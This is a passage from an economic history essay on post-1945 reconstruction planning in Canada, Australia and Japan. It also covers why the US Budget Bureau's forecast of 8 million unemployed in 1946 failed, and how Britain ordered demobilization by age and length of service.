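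Howe presented the Government of Canada's *Canadian White Paper on Employment and Income* (1945) to Parliament in April. It contains an estimate of the problem that a reader can check line by line. In June 1944 the forces held 784,000 people and war industry outside farming another 1,055,000. The government then asked how many of them would need a job that had not existed in 1939:

| Step | People |
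|---|---|
| In the forces or war industry, June 1944 | 1,839,000 |
| Could return to farms, civilian industry and schools at 1939 levels | more than 600,000 |
| Would retire, withdraw from work, stay in the forces, study or be between jobs | more than 350,000 |
| Jobs needed above the 1939 level | fewer than 900,000 |

Population growth would add about 60,000 a year to the last figure. Even without that, Canada needed about a quarter more jobs than it had in 1939, a large increase to expect from private employers. The 350,000 is the weakest part of the estimate, because the government did not say how many people it expected in each group. American estimates had the same problem with women who had taken war jobs. The Canadian government was estimating how many jobs the country needed, and did not predict a particular level of unemployment.

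Officials then divided the spending that would create those jobs into exports, private investment, household consumption and public investment. The government could not control foreign buyers, but it could lend them money, and it set a target of at least C$1.75 billion a year for exports. That was half the wartime level and, in quantity, about 15 percent more than before the war. The government could encourage private investment through taxes and credit. It did not want to keep people employed by expanding government enterprises.

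The Government of Canada promised "a high and stable level of employment and income" and denied that this was a lower target than full employment. Canada depended on exports and had long winters, so some unemployment would come from causes that the government could not remove at once. For the months between victory in Europe and victory over Japan, it expected the demand for workers and materials to exceed the supply, and planned to keep controls on scarce goods. It said it could not see further ahead with any certainty, so it gave detailed policies only for that period, which, as in Britain, turned out to last three months.

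By mid-1946 most former servicemen were in civilian work, or in education or training with government support, according to Statistics Canada's *Post-War Reconstruction*. The unemployment rate was a little over 3 percent that year and lower the next. The government had let firms write off postponed investments faster against tax, and by July 1946 it had approved C$364 million of such investments, two-thirds of it for machinery. Builders completed 47,000 new homes in 1945. Long found that by the autumn of 1946 the labor force had returned to its 1941 share of the population, which suggests the government had been right to expect many people to leave the labor force.

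The Canadian Encyclopedia calls Howe's program very successful. Howe was right about the shortage of goods, but it is harder to know how many jobs the program created, because some firms would have bought the same machines without the tax concession. Their equipment was worn out and their customers were waiting.

### Australia

Australia set up its Department of Post-War Reconstruction in December 1942, the first full department of its kind in the four countries. Ben Chifley, the first minister, was also treasurer. H. C. Coombs, a 36-year-old economist, became the department's director-general in January 1943.

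Coombs did not try to build a large organization. Most of the staff were young economists whom the wartime public service had conscripted, and they worked mainly by coordinating other agencies. Their responsibilities included full employment, new welfare payments, housing, hospitals and support for universities. Once a program was running, the department usually handed it to a permanent agency. The department also drew up the first plan for releasing the armed forces, which the cabinet approved in June 1944, more than a year before Japan surrendered. The department resembled the NRPB in size and method, but Coombs worked for the minister who controlled the budget.

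The department's main weakness was constitutional. The federal government ran the war economy under its defense power, which the courts would read more narrowly in peacetime. In August 1944 it asked voters for fourteen additional powers for five years, including power over employment. The proposal failed, with about 46 percent voting yes and majorities in only two of the six states. The defeat resembled Congress's abolition of the NRPB the year before, except that it left the government's planners in place.

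Coombs's economists therefore had to rely on what the federal government already controlled, chiefly its spending, income tax and the central bank. Their White Paper, *Full Employment in Australia*, came out in May 1945. In it, the government accepted responsibility for keeping total spending high enough to employ everyone who wanted work. For comparison, it cited the years between the wars, when on average more than a tenth of those who wanted work had none, and over a quarter had none at the worst of the depression. But it expected shortages of labor and materials in the first years of peace.

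At the end of the war, almost 600,000 people were in the Australian forces, about one in twelve of the population. Their general release ran from October 1945 to February 1947. Veterans had preference for many jobs and could get help with training and land. Unemployment averaged about 2 percent over the next three decades, lower than most supporters of the White Paper had expected. The department closed in March 1950, after a conservative government took office, but by then most of its programs belonged to other agencies.

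### Who could act, and who expected a slump

In Britain, Canada and Australia, the planners worked for ministers who could change what the government did. Planners had the most power in Britain and Canada, because the departments that planned the transition also controlled labour, contracts and materials. In Australia, Coombs had to persuade other departments, although it must have helped that his minister was also the treasurer. The closest American equivalent, the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, was not created until October 1944.

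Parliamentary government made this easier. A cabinet with a majority could publish a plan and pass the laws it needed, while Roosevelt depended on a Congress that had turned against the NRPB. Britain also planned under a coalition, which made its plans more likely to survive a change of government than one party's would have been. When Labour won the election of July 1945, its ministers inherited schemes that several of them had helped to write, including Bevin's.

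In the three White Papers, the governments expected demand to exceed what the economy could supply in the first years of peace, with unemployment in particular places and trades, whereas many in Washington forecast immediate mass unemployment. Manpower budgets may have helped officials reach this view, since those who had spent the war allocating scarce workers could see how much other work was waiting for them. Britain's need for exports and houses was also obvious.

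However, the White Papers were political documents. Canada published its own two months before a federal election, when the government had every reason to sound confident. None of the three papers included an unemployment forecast that anyone could later check. The governments were right about the shortages, but they had taken less risk of being proved wrong than an American economist who published a numerical forecast.

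### Japan

Months before Japan surrendered, its Foreign Ministry secretly brought together economists and other specialists to prepare for a defeat they thought inevitable. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Postwar reconstruction of the Japanese economy* (1992) translates the report they issued in September 1946, more than a year after the soldiers had begun to go home. The government could hardly announce plans for defeat while it was still fighting, and the group had no way to prepare factories or employment offices.

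On November 16, 1945, Japan's welfare minister gave the cabinet official estimates of demobilized soldiers and people losing their jobs. Histories of the period usually put the total at about 13 million. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *戦後労働経済の分析*, an analysis of the postwar labor economy that officials wrote around 1949, puts it at 30 to 40 percent of the labor force. That would be 10 to 14 million people, based on the labor force of about 34.6 million in the 1947 census, so the usual total is plausible. The economist Kenichi Ohno gives a lower figure in *Post War Recovery 1945 1949* (2024), writing that people expected joblessness to reach 10 million.

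But the November figures counted people who had left a job or military post, or whom officials expected to leave one later, rather than people who were unemployed. A soldier who came home and went straight to work on the family farm was still in the total. In Aichi prefecture, around the industrial city of Nagoya, the "unemployment estimate" of 446,000 was made up of 137,000 demobilized soldiers, 300,000 people from closed factories and 9,000 others, mainly repatriates. Only 155,000 of them were unemployed.

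The government's first proposals were modest for a problem of this size. It wanted people to return to their former jobs, employers to fill new posts with local residents, and provincial research institutes to take on educated workers. It also wanted employers to replace women, older people and the very young with adult men where they could. This would have given jobs to the men the government worried about most by taking them from others. Prime Minister Kijuro Shidehara announced a dam-building program that month, partly to provide jobs.

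Later counts were much lower, but they differed according to whom officials included:

| Date | People counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | Had left or would leave the forces or a job | 30–40% of the labor force |
| December 1945 | Increase since May in registered people without work | 2.6 million |
| December 1945 | The same, with allowance for black-market traders, day laborers and people who had not registered | 4–4.5 million |
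| April 1946 | Unemployed, or had worked only one to seven days | 2.6 million |
| April 1946 | The same, plus those who had worked 8 to 19 days | 4.8 million |
| August 1946 | The welfare minister's total | 5 million |
| October 1947 | Had an income but needed more work to live | 4.0 million |

The August 1946 figure comes from *Japan's Unemployed* (1946), a short report in New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star. The minister planned to put 1.3 million people into industry, 1.5 million into repairing war damage, a million into public works and 200,000 into projects for the occupation forces. That adds up to 4 million, so the plan would have left a million people without a job even if it had fully succeeded.

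Most of those who had left the forces and war plants had found some kind of work. In mid-November 1945, Chiba prefecture, east of Tokyo, looked into what its 120,000 former servicemen were doing. About 60,000 were in business, 40,000 were farming and 3,500 were in industry. About 20,000 were still unemployed, and most of them were dealing on the black market. Farm families could take in relatives whether or not they needed the labor, and petty trade needed little money to start. The government encouraged the move into farming, and the Japanese Ministry of Finance describes cultivation programs meant partly to provide jobs.

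Employers were short of workers at the same time. In 1945 and 1946 the employment offices had about half as many applicants as vacancies, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. A former Tokyo professor named Kitaoka tried to explain the shortage in a December 1945 newspaper article, included in the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *Press translations [Japan]* (1945). He believed that more than six million people were out of work and that most of them did not want a job. Rations were too small for anyone doing heavy labor. Workers had to travel to the countryside to buy more food, which left no time for regular hours, and black-market dealing paid better than factory work. Farm families could also earn more by staying at home.

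Kitaoka wanted to cut the ration and let people buy more of their food on an open market, and calling the unemployed unwilling to work supported that proposal. But the article also describes them as working day and night to get enough to eat. Unemployment statistics did not classify such people well, because they were not looking for a job. Some of them would have been hungrier in a job at official wages.

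The factories held much hidden unemployment too. Plants with five or more workers employed 2.2 million people in December 1945 and 3.5 million in 1947, almost 50 percent more than in the mid-1930s, while production was only 30 to 50 percent of its prewar level. The ministry attributed this to inflation. Prices rose faster than wages, so labor became cheap, and firms could meet the payroll by borrowing or by selling stocks of materials at rising prices. They kept people on in the hope that production would recover. The burden fell on workers' living standards, which at the end of 1948 were still only 42 percent of the prewar level.

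The official unemployment count was falling by then, but in January 1948, 9.1 million people worked fewer than 34 hours in the survey week. The ministry thought that in a country this poor, with little unemployment insurance, unemployment could fall because conditions were bad. People without savings or benefits cannot wait for a proper job, so they take a few hours of whatever work they can find. The count might rise as the economy returned to normal, because more people could afford to look for regular work.

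Part of the hidden unemployment became visible in 1949, when the occupation authorities made the government balance its budget and end the inflation. Firms began to dismiss surplus workers they had kept on. *日本における失業対策事業史再考* (宮地, 2014), a history of Japan's unemployment relief works, records that the number of registered day laborers rose from 104,000 in May 1949 to 410,000 the following April. A law passed in May 1949 had local governments hire the poorest of the unemployed. Officials were supposed to find them regular jobs within six months, but could do little except give advice and keep the relief wage low enough to make them want to leave. The economist Hiromi Arisawa, who chaired the government's council on unemployment, recalled that the work was mostly a pretext for paying people. Many workers stayed in the program into old age. The government stopped admitting new workers in 1971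 and repealed the law in 1995.

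## How Washington forecast eight million unemployed, and why it was wrong

American officials made a numerical forecast of postwar unemployment, which the three White Papers had not done. On October 2, 1945, seven weeks after fighting stopped in the Pacific, the director of the Budget Bureau sent a House committee a staff memorandum, *Estimate of Unemployment in 1946* (1945). The staff expected unemployment to peak at 8 million early in 1946, about 6 million more than in the first week of September.

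Actual unemployment in the first quarter of 1946 was 2.7 million. The forecasters had also warned of weak demand and a tendency for prices to fall, but shops and factories could not keep up with their customers, and prices and wages rose. We can follow the mistake closely because the economists published their equations, compared them with events and argued about the causes for several years.

### Samuelson's wartime warnings

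Samuelson had already applied the argument behind the forecast to the coming peace in a 1944 article in The New Republic. The federal government was spending $100 billion a year, half of it borrowed. He compared this to building the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal's system of dams and power plants, twice every Tuesday. The makers of cars, aircraft, ships and electronics had the best prospects after the war, but he thought together they could not keep even a third of their workers.

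Samuelson knew about people's accumulated savings and about *pent-up demand*, the purchases of goods, houses and equipment that the war had postponed. He expected both to matter more in the years after the shock of demobilization and reconversion. The Washington forecasters largely shared this judgment about timing, which was the weak point in the argument.

However, he predicted a "spotty" period rather than a uniform slump, with some trades short of goods while others laid people off, so he wanted the government to unwind its controls gradually. He also proposed that cuts in government spending should not exceed the growth of civilian spending by more than $10 billion in any six-month period.

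The government broke this limit almost at once. Between the first half and the last quarter of 1945, its purchases fell by $41 billion at an annual rate, while private spending rose by $19.5 billion. If Samuelson also meant an annual rate, the cuts exceeded the growth in private spending by about twice the amount he thought safe, and there was still no slump.

The economist David Henderson, a critic of Keynesian policy, draws a similar conclusion about Samuelson's conditional warning of 1943. In *The U.S. Postwar Miracle* (Henderson 2010), he points out that the government did not taper off war production, provided little work relief and moved from huge deficits to surpluses. Policy therefore came close to Samuelson's bad case, but private employers hired millions of the people who had lost their jobs.

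Henderson passes over two differences. Price control was still in force during the winter when the forecasters expected unemployment to peak. Also, Samuelson's 1943 warning was about a war ending within six months, but the war lasted two years longer. On the figures Woytinsky used, households saved another $74 billion in 1944 and 1945, so they were much better able to keep spending than Samuelson had allowed for.

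### How the method worked

In 1945 Everett Hagen ran the fiscal policy and program planning division of OWMR. He collected projections from economists in and around the government, and immediately after V-J Day his office drew up two of its own, one more favorable than the other. Few of the estimates he had collected fell outside that range. *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period* (Hagen and Kirkpatrick 1947) describes the whole procedure.

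The method started from total spending. Gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, equals what households, firms, government and foreign buyers spend on it. Hagen divided this spending into two parts. *Autonomous expenditure* is assumed not to depend on current income, so the forecaster sets it outside the model. The model calculates *induced expenditure*, chiefly everyday consumption, from income. The figures below are for the first quarter of 1946, in billions of dollars at annual rates and early-1945 prices.

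1. Set autonomous expenditure. Hagen took government purchases of 49.0 from the official schedules for cutting war orders and releasing soldiers. He added 13.3 for private investment and net exports, 10.5 for durable goods such as cars, and 6.0 for rent. Cars counted as autonomous because factories would sell every one they could build, so the supply would determine the total. He allowed another 2.0 for clothes and household goods that people had gone without. That made 80.8.

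2. Work out how much income households would have. The staff assumed three possible levels of GNP: 140, 160 and 180. At each level they subtracted taxes and the profits that companies would keep, and added benefits such as discharge pay. A straight line through the three results gave disposable income, the income people have left after tax, as 45.2 + 0.468 GNP. Households would thus receive about 47 cents of each extra dollar of output.

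3. Calculate induced expenditure. Between 1929 and 1940, people had spent about 43 cents of each extra dollar of disposable income on nondurable goods, such as food and clothing, and 20 cents on services other than rent. Combining these habits with the income line gave 36.9 + 0.294 GNP. Hagen then took off 3.5, because service businesses were still short of workers and premises.

4. Solve for output. Total spending has to equal GNP, so:

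   GNP = 80.8 + 36.9 − 3.5 + 0.294 GNP

   GNP = 114.2 ÷ 0.706 = 161.8

5. Convert output into jobs. The staff subtracted military pay and interest on the public debt from GNP, then divided the rest by output per worker. They expected the working week to shrink from 44.6 hours to 40 by the end of 1946, and output per hour to fall by 6 percent as people left munitions plants for less productive work. The answer was 46.5 million civilian jobs.

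6. Take unemployment as what is left. Hagen expected a labor force of 62.8 million, including 8.2 million in the armed forces. Subtracting those 8.2 million and the 46.5 million with civilian jobs left 8.1 million people, about 15 percent of the civilian labor force.

The fourth step represents the downward spiral Samuelson feared. It divides by 0.706, which is the same as multiplying by 1.42, so each dollar the government stopped spending would reduce output by $1.42 unless another autonomous item rose to replace it.

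Michael Sapir, a Budget Bureau economist who had worked on another of the government's projections, wrote the fullest account of the failure, *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period* (1949). He concentrated on Hagen's figures because they were typical and Hagen had published them. Sapir described the method as a simplified and truncated version of Keynes's system. It left out people's accumulated savings, rising prices and businessmen's expectations.

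### Where the unemployment figure went wrong

Sapir adjusted the actual employment figures to the older census definitions that Hagen had used, so the two sets are comparable:

| First quarter of 1946 (millions) | Forecast | Actual | Effect on unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force, including armed forces | 62.8 | 59.2 | −3.6 |
| Civilian employment | 46.5 | 51.3 | −4.8 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 | +3.0 |
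| Unemployment | 8.1 | 2.7 | −5.4 |

The armed services released 3 million more people than their schedules had allowed for, which should have pushed unemployment above the forecast. Many people in Washington had found the official schedules implausible, according to Sapir, but the forecasters did not try to substitute faster ones. Unemployment stayed below the forecast anyway because civilian employment was 4.8 million higher than expected and the labor force was 3.6 million smaller.

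Hagen and Kirkpatrick traced much of the labor force error to veterans. They had overlooked the possibility that soldiers might rest before looking for work, and from November 1945 these breaks kept between 1.5 and 2 million people out of the civilian labor force. War workers also went home or retired faster than expected. None of these people were counted as unemployed, because they were not looking for work.

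The method made the unemployment forecast very sensitive to such mistakes. Woytinsky calculated the effect in *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"* (Woytinsky, Nienstaedt and colleagues, 1947). An error of 3 percent in the labor force comes to about 2 million people. Errors of 3 percent or more in output, productivity and hours could together put employment off by 10 percent, or 6 million jobs. Unemployment is the labor force minus employment, so the forecast could be wrong by 8 million. He concluded that even "the most fantastic mistake" would fall within the method's legitimate margin of error.

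Eight million is a worst case, because it assumes that every error goes in the same direction. But Woytinsky was right that small errors in forecasting employment and the labor force can produce a large error in unemployment. Hagen's employment forecast was off by less than 10 percent and his labor force forecast by about 6 percent, yet his unemployment forecast was three times too high.

The forecasters predicted too few jobs mainly because they misjudged what people would spend and so predicted too little output. Their assumption about productivity was not to blame. By Sapir's rough estimate, output per hour in private nonfarm industry fell by about 6 percent between early 1945 and the spring of 1946, almost exactly as Hagen had expected.

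### The spending that the forecasters missed

Actual spending in the first quarter of 1946 differed from the forecast in almost every category:

| Annual rate, $ billion | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Private investment and net exports | 13.3 | 23.1 |
| Consumer durables | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| Consumer nondurables | 58.2 | 75.1 |
| Services, including rent | 30.8 | 34.2 |
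| GNP | 161.8 | 183.7 |

The actual figures are in the prices of the time. Sapir put actual GNP at $175.4 billion in the early-1945 prices that Hagen used, so rising prices account for a little over a third of the gap and higher real output accounts for the rest.

Government purchases fell much further than Hagen had assumed, but investment and exports exceeded his figure by slightly more, so total autonomous spending was $83.5 billion, close to his 80.8. Putting the correct total into the equation gives 116.9 ÷ 0.706, or about $166 billion. Sapir did a similar calculation and got 167. A forecaster who had known all the autonomous spending in advance would therefore still have expected heavy unemployment.

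Nondurable goods made up $16.9 billion of the $21.9 billion gap. During the war people could not buy cars or refrigerators, and they saved the money instead of spending it on more food and clothing, so their spending on nondurables stayed close to its prewar relation to income. The forecasters assumed this would continue until cars came back, apart from the small allowance for postponed purchases. But after the war, people who still could not buy a car bought clothes, food, drink and jewelry. By early 1946 spending on nondurables was 18 percent higher than the prewar relation implied.

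Lawrence Klein, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on economic models, blamed the error mostly on this assumption. *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product* (Klein, 1946) was in print by August, within a year of the forecasts. The economist John Cochrane doubts that an academic journal would publish such an analysis so quickly today (*Negative stimulus 1946*, Cochrane, 2012). Klein opened by recalling the headlines about 8 million unemployed and wrote that economists who had warned of deflation should have been stressing inflation (quoted in Econlib, 2012).

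Klein thought that families first decide how much of their income to spend in total and then choose what to buy, so if there are no cars, they buy something else. Before the war, total consumption had risen by about 81 cents for each extra dollar of disposable income. Applied to actual income in the first quarter of 1946, this prewar relation predicts consumption of $118.6 billion, close to the actual $121.0 billion. On this account, rationing, price control and war bond campaigns had held spending down for a few years, and the forecasters had mistaken this for a habit.

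Sapir accepted much of this but found it "a little too pat". If people were buying clothes only because they could not get cars, spending on clothes should have eased off as cars returned. But people bought more durables and more nondurables during 1946, and by the last quarter total consumption was $5 billion above the prewar relation, so a return to prewar habits could not fully explain the rise.

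The forecasters' other large error was to underestimate households' disposable income. Congress cut taxes by more than they had assumed, wages and farm prices rose, and companies paid out slightly more of their profits. Veterans also received more in discharge pay and benefits than they had earned as soldiers, so releasing them early increased the money households could spend even though it reduced the government's payroll. By early 1946, households had $9 billion to $10 billion more in disposable income than Hagen's line gave for the same level of output.

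Sapir tested these explanations by correcting one item at a time and leaving the others as the forecasters had them:

| GNP, annual rate, $ billion | Last quarter of 1945 | First quarter of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 165 | 162 |
| With correct autonomous spending | 173 | 167 |
| With the correct income line | 171 | 172 |
| With the prewar relation for total consumption | 177 | 170 |
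| Actual, in current prices | 185 | 184 |

No single correction explains the whole error, and because the corrections overlap, their sum would exceed it. Klein's explanation works best for the end of 1945, when it accounts for about 60 percent of the error, but by early 1946 the income line matters slightly more. This is why Sapir thought Klein had claimed too much for the consumption relation.

### What the equations left out

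The forecast was wrong partly because it treated investment as independent of sales. Before V-E Day, the Commerce Department asked manufacturers how much they planned to spend on plant and equipment over the next year. They planned to spend $4.5 billion, two and a half times their yearly average for 1929 to 1940, even though they expected sales consistent with a GNP of only about $150 billion. Hagen and Kirkpatrick noted that firms would tend to invest more if sales turned out better. But the equations did not let higher sales raise investment, so when sales did turn out better, the method could not show how sales and investment were increasing each other.

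Firms also had a reason to keep workers they did not yet need. Until the end of 1945, a company in the excess profits tax bracket would have paid most of any extra profit in tax, so keeping a worker on had a net cost of only 14.5 cents for each dollar of wages. Hagen and Kirkpatrick thought that makers of durable goods had kept staff while they retooled, partly because of the tax, and that their own forecast had therefore underestimated employment in the last quarter of 1945 by nearly a million.

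Other explanations are harder to measure. Sapir believed that people wanted to enjoy themselves after years of strain, and that veterans and their families were probably the freest spenders. He wondered whether the forecasters had been too young to take the aftermath of earlier wars seriously. A government survey in early 1946 found that most families did not plan to use their savings to buy goods that year. This seems to count against pent-up demand, but Sapir pointed out that the survey had left out the most important question, which was whether having savings made families willing to spend more of their income. A family with $800 in war bonds might keep the bonds and still feel free to spend more of each week's pay.

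The economist Clark Warburton, in the same set of comments as Woytinsky, objected that Hagen had ignored the money supply. He compared the forecasters to someone who predicts the height of a crop from the usual proportions of root, stalk and head, without considering the rain. In his analogy the Federal Reserve was a rain-making device that had caused a drought in the early 1930s and had lately produced far too much water. Warburton's criticism fits the direction of the error, since a country with a greatly enlarged money supply was more likely to have inflation than a slump. But he offered no unemployment estimate of his own to compare with Hagen's.

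### Forecasters who did better

Woytinsky had the best-known success. He reasoned that demand runs ahead of supply for some time after a major war, and that a downward spiral cannot begin until output catches up. He wrote that people in wartime save mainly "for a bright day", when they can buy a car or a house, rather than for a rainy day as they do in peacetime. He therefore studied the labor market directly, looking at how fast soldiers, munitions workers and married women would leave their wartime roles and how many of them would want another job. According to Sapir, Woytinsky expected unemployment to peak in March 1946 and to stand at 2.3 million in August. The August figure was 2.1 million, and his timing was almost exactly right.

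His forecast of output was no better than Hagen's. For 1946 he projected a GNP of $160 billion in 1944 prices, lower than Hagen's figure for the year, and he reconciled this with full employment by assuming a much sharper fall in productivity than occurred. He formed his main estimates in the summer and early autumn of 1945 but didn't publish the article containing them until March 1946. By then he could already report that the first months of peace had matched his expectations.

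Several others also expected a tight labor market. The Econometric Institute, a private firm that sold forecasts to businessmen, predicted in August 1945 that about 2.3 million people would be unemployed the following May, and the census found 2.3 million. Sapir could not tell how the firm had reached its forecast, because it kept its methods private. It had overestimated both the armed forces and the total labor force by about 2 million, and these errors cancelled out. In an Oxford bulletin that September, the economist Josef Steindl predicted that pent-up demand would start a boom in the spring of 1946.

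Rufus Tucker published a projection in January 1945, months before Hagen's. When he later converted it to the same prices and the same twelve months, July 1945 to June 1946, it showed GNP of $192 billion. Hagen had forecast $170 billion. The actual figure was about $181 billion, so Tucker's forecast was too high by about as much as Hagen's was too low. Tucker expected 4.15 million unemployed and Hagen expected 6 million, but the actual average was 2.1 million. Tucker was much closer than Hagen on consumption, forecasting $111 billion when the actual figure was $113 billion. A government that had followed Tucker's forecast would at least have been watching for inflation.

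The use of mathematical models does not fully explain the failure. In the summer of 1945, Klein used an econometric model and correctly expected inflation and low unemployment, though he kept the results "under lock and key", as Sapir put it. Forecasters outside government were also wrong. In *What Was Wrong in Forecasts of Postwar Depression?*, Woytinsky (1947) noted that people in New York, Chicago and Boston had made projections too. He wrote that the worst, with 20 million or more unemployed, came from union research offices and from journalists campaigning for deficit spending (reproduced in Cafe Hayek, 2012).

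Most of the better forecasters began by asking whether goods or customers would be scarce. Woytinsky accused Hagen of deciding the answer in advance and then finding regression lines to confirm it. The charge has some merit, but one accurate forecast is weak evidence of skill, because so many people made forecasts in 1945 that some were bound to come close. Sapir wanted to see whether the same people would be right the next time.

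### Forecasts or projections

The Budget Bureau's staff had said from the start that their figures were "hypothetical projections, not actual forecasts". They had assumed that existing laws and policies would continue, and they offered the estimates as a basis for recommending new ones. Such a projection is a warning about what will happen if nobody acts, so it will turn out wrong if the government heeds it.

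Hagen and Kirkpatrick gave two more reasons for avoiding the word "forecast". First, they had left out emergency spending on public works, since one purpose of the exercise was to find out whether the country would need it. Second, their unemployment figure was meant to measure slack in the economy. In a real slump, some people without jobs would sell things door to door, open small shops or go back to a family farm, and the census would not count them as unemployed. Japan's statistics for the same period had this problem.

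These points about method were fair, but they explain little of the forecast's error. The government did not prevent 8 million people from being unemployed through a public works program. Nor were millions of people getting by in marginal trades without being counted as unemployed, because employers were short of workers. Some policy assumptions were wrong, since Congress cut taxes more than expected and the government relaxed price and wage controls. But correcting the whole income line, which includes these changes and several unrelated to policy, closes only about half of the gap for early 1946. The assumption about nondurable goods and the oversight about resting veterans were ordinary mistakes of judgment.

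Hagen and Kirkpatrick were not consistent about the label, since they called the more favorable projection "the most probable single forecast". Sapir conceded that the hedge was "not quite legitimate, psychologically if not methodologically", and recalled that economists, businessmen and the press had all treated the figures as predictions. The House committee had asked the Budget Bureau for the probable size of unemployment. Most readers who get a single number in answer to that question will remember it and forget the conditions attached.

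### Whether the forecasts changed policy

Critics soon argued that the forecasts had made inflation worse by leading the government to prepare for deflation. Officials who expected a slump had reason to cut taxes generously and to be relaxed about prices and wages.

Sapir rejected this. The forecasters had recommended firm price and wage controls and assumed they would continue. They had neither expected nor recommended tax cuts as large as those Congress passed. Business and Congress had been pressing for lower taxes since before V-J Day, and lobbyists and newspapers wanted an end to price control whatever the economists said. Sapir thought economists had much less influence on policy than their critics supposed.

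As one of the forecasters, he had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports him, because demands for tax cuts came before the October memorandum. The strongest case against the forecasters is that people who disagreed with their advice could still use their number. A member of Congress who wanted to cut taxes could cite 8 million unemployed and ignore the recommendation to keep controls. Nobody has shown how many votes this changed, if any.

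In 1946 A. G. Hart, an economist who was otherwise critical of the forecasters, suggested that the forecast had done a different kind of damage, and Sapir agreed. Economists were among the people best able to explain why the government should not drop its controls in a hurry, but once they had predicted a depression in the middle of a boom, they found it harder to get anyone to listen. The direction of the error therefore mattered more than its size. Sapir thought an equally large error in the other direction would have hurt far less, because the forecasters would have judged the economic climate correctly and officials would have prepared for the right problem.

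In The New Republic, Samuelson hoped his warnings would make the public and policymakers worry enough about unemployment to act. This can work if the predicted danger arrives, but a single alarming number gives people little reason to prepare for the opposite danger. His article was more balanced than the later forecasts because it discussed both inflation and unemployment.

### The case for ranges

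Sapir concluded that forecasters should work out several projections with different assumptions about taxes, prices and wages, and should put a range around each figure, even if the range was only a hunch.

Hagen's office had prepared two projections, both showing 8.1 million unemployed in the first quarter of 1946. By the spring of 1947, unemployment fell to 5.6 million in the more favorable projection and rose to 9.3 million in the other. The office assumed in both that price controls would hold. Neither projection included a boom, although some economists in Washington were expecting one, so anyone who prepared for the whole range would have prepared only for slumps of differing severity. Hagen had built the range around estimates that other economists sent him, so it reflected their disagreements but not the error most of them shared.

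A range that reflected the forecasters' uncertainty would have been uncomfortably wide. Sapir calculated that a margin of $10 billion on either side of a GNP forecast meant a range of 5 or 6 million jobs. At the low end the government would need to create work, and at the high end it would need to restrain spending. He thought officials might need more precision than economists could supply.

Klein was more hopeful in a comment printed with Sapir's review. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that GNP will be between $157 billion and $183 billion, and full employment requires $195 billion. The whole range is below full employment, so the government should stimulate the economy even though it cannot say exactly how much stimulus is needed. For a range that extends to both sides of full employment, Klein suggested giving the agencies that fight inflation enough resources for the worst inflation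 in the range, and the agencies that fight unemployment enough for the worst unemployment.

Morris Copeland, another economist who commented on the review, objected that a wide range leaves the decision to a reader who probably knows less than the forecaster. He wanted Klein to commit to a narrower range, and pointed out that someone deciding on policy needs to know at least whether output is likely to rise or fall. That is a reasonable demand in ordinary years, but most of the government's forecasters had made that prediction in 1945 and got it wrong.

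In the autumn of 1945, following Klein's rule would have meant keeping the price-control offices fully staffed while also keeping public works plans and unemployment benefits ready. The National Resources Planning Board had asked for much the same thing two years earlier. Preparing for both outcomes would have cost more than preparing for one, because some of those offices would have ended up with more money and staff than they needed.

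## Deciding who left the armed forces first

Everett Hagen's forecast used official schedules that overstated the number of people in uniform by 3 million, because the American forces shrank much faster than their commanders had planned. A government can't release an army all at once, because ships and discharge centers can handle only so many people at a time and some soldiers have to stay to occupy enemy territory. Somebody therefore has to decide the order in which the others leave and how fast they go. Britain and the United States chose the order carefully and explained its principles to their soldiers before Germany surrendered, but they had much less control over the speed.

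### Britain's mistake after the First World War

In 1918 Britain began releasing soldiers under a scheme that officials had devised the year before, which let a man go home once a job was waiting for him. The scheme was meant to supply factories with workers and keep discharged soldiers out of unemployment. But the men with job offers tended to be those who had joined up last, since their employers still knew them. Those who had served longest were generally the last to leave, according to an article in The Conversation on demobilization after the two wars. Soldiers mutinied at camps in Calais and Folkestone, and 3,000 demonstrated in central London.

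According to *Manpower*, the official history of Britain's wartime labour policy (Parker, 1957), the scheme broke down partly because people abused it and partly because it was unfair in itself. Winston Churchill became war secretary in January 1919 and soon replaced the scheme with release based on age, length of service and wounds.

### Bevin's age-and-service groups

In November 1942 a committee of officials recommended releasing people in groups set by age and length of service. Ministers reopened the matter in 1943, when they saw that the war might end in two stages. Churchill, by then prime minister, wanted a plan that put military needs first and that everyone would recognize to be "as fair as may be between man and man".

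A committee of junior ministers then proposed treating fathers as five years older than they were, and counting a long overseas tour at one and a half times the normal rate if the soldier was still abroad when Germany fell. Critics pointed out that the divisions that had fought all through the African campaign and had just come home would get no extra credit for their time overseas. Ernest Bevin's Ministry of Labour argued for using only age and length of service. The War Cabinet largely agreed with the ministry in December 1943, and the government published the scheme in September 1944.

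The rule treated two months of service as equal to one year of age. To compare two soldiers, add each man's age to half the number of months he has served:

- A man of 22 with four years' service: 22 + 48 ÷ 2 = 46
- A man of 40 with one year's service: 40 + 12 ÷ 2 = 46

Two soldiers who each had a combined total of 46 for age and service belonged to the same group. A year later both would have 53, because each would be a year older and have served twelve more months. Everyone else's total would also rise by seven, so the order would stay the same, and a soldier could look up his group number once and rely on it. The main exceptions were men aged 50 and over and married women, who could ask to leave before the rest.

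*Officers advanced school* (1945), a briefing for RAF officers from the Officers Advanced Training School, explained that the rule left out marriage, children and overseas service because these could change or depended on opportunity. Older men were more likely to have families anyway, and men who had served abroad for more than six months got an extra day of paid leave for each month abroad. A Ministry of Information survey of 512 men released between May and October 1945 supports the point about families, as 78 percent were 35 or older and 87 percent were married.

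Some thought extra leave was not enough. Lieutenant-Colonel John Profumo, a member of Parliament serving in Italy, came home for a debate in November 1944. He told the House of Commons that most people accepted the plan as "basically sound and equitable", but that the lack of credit for overseas service was causing the widest concern among the troops (Hansard, 1944). He also asked who would decide that the forces could not spare a man whose turn had come, and feared that commanders would hold on to their most useful men.

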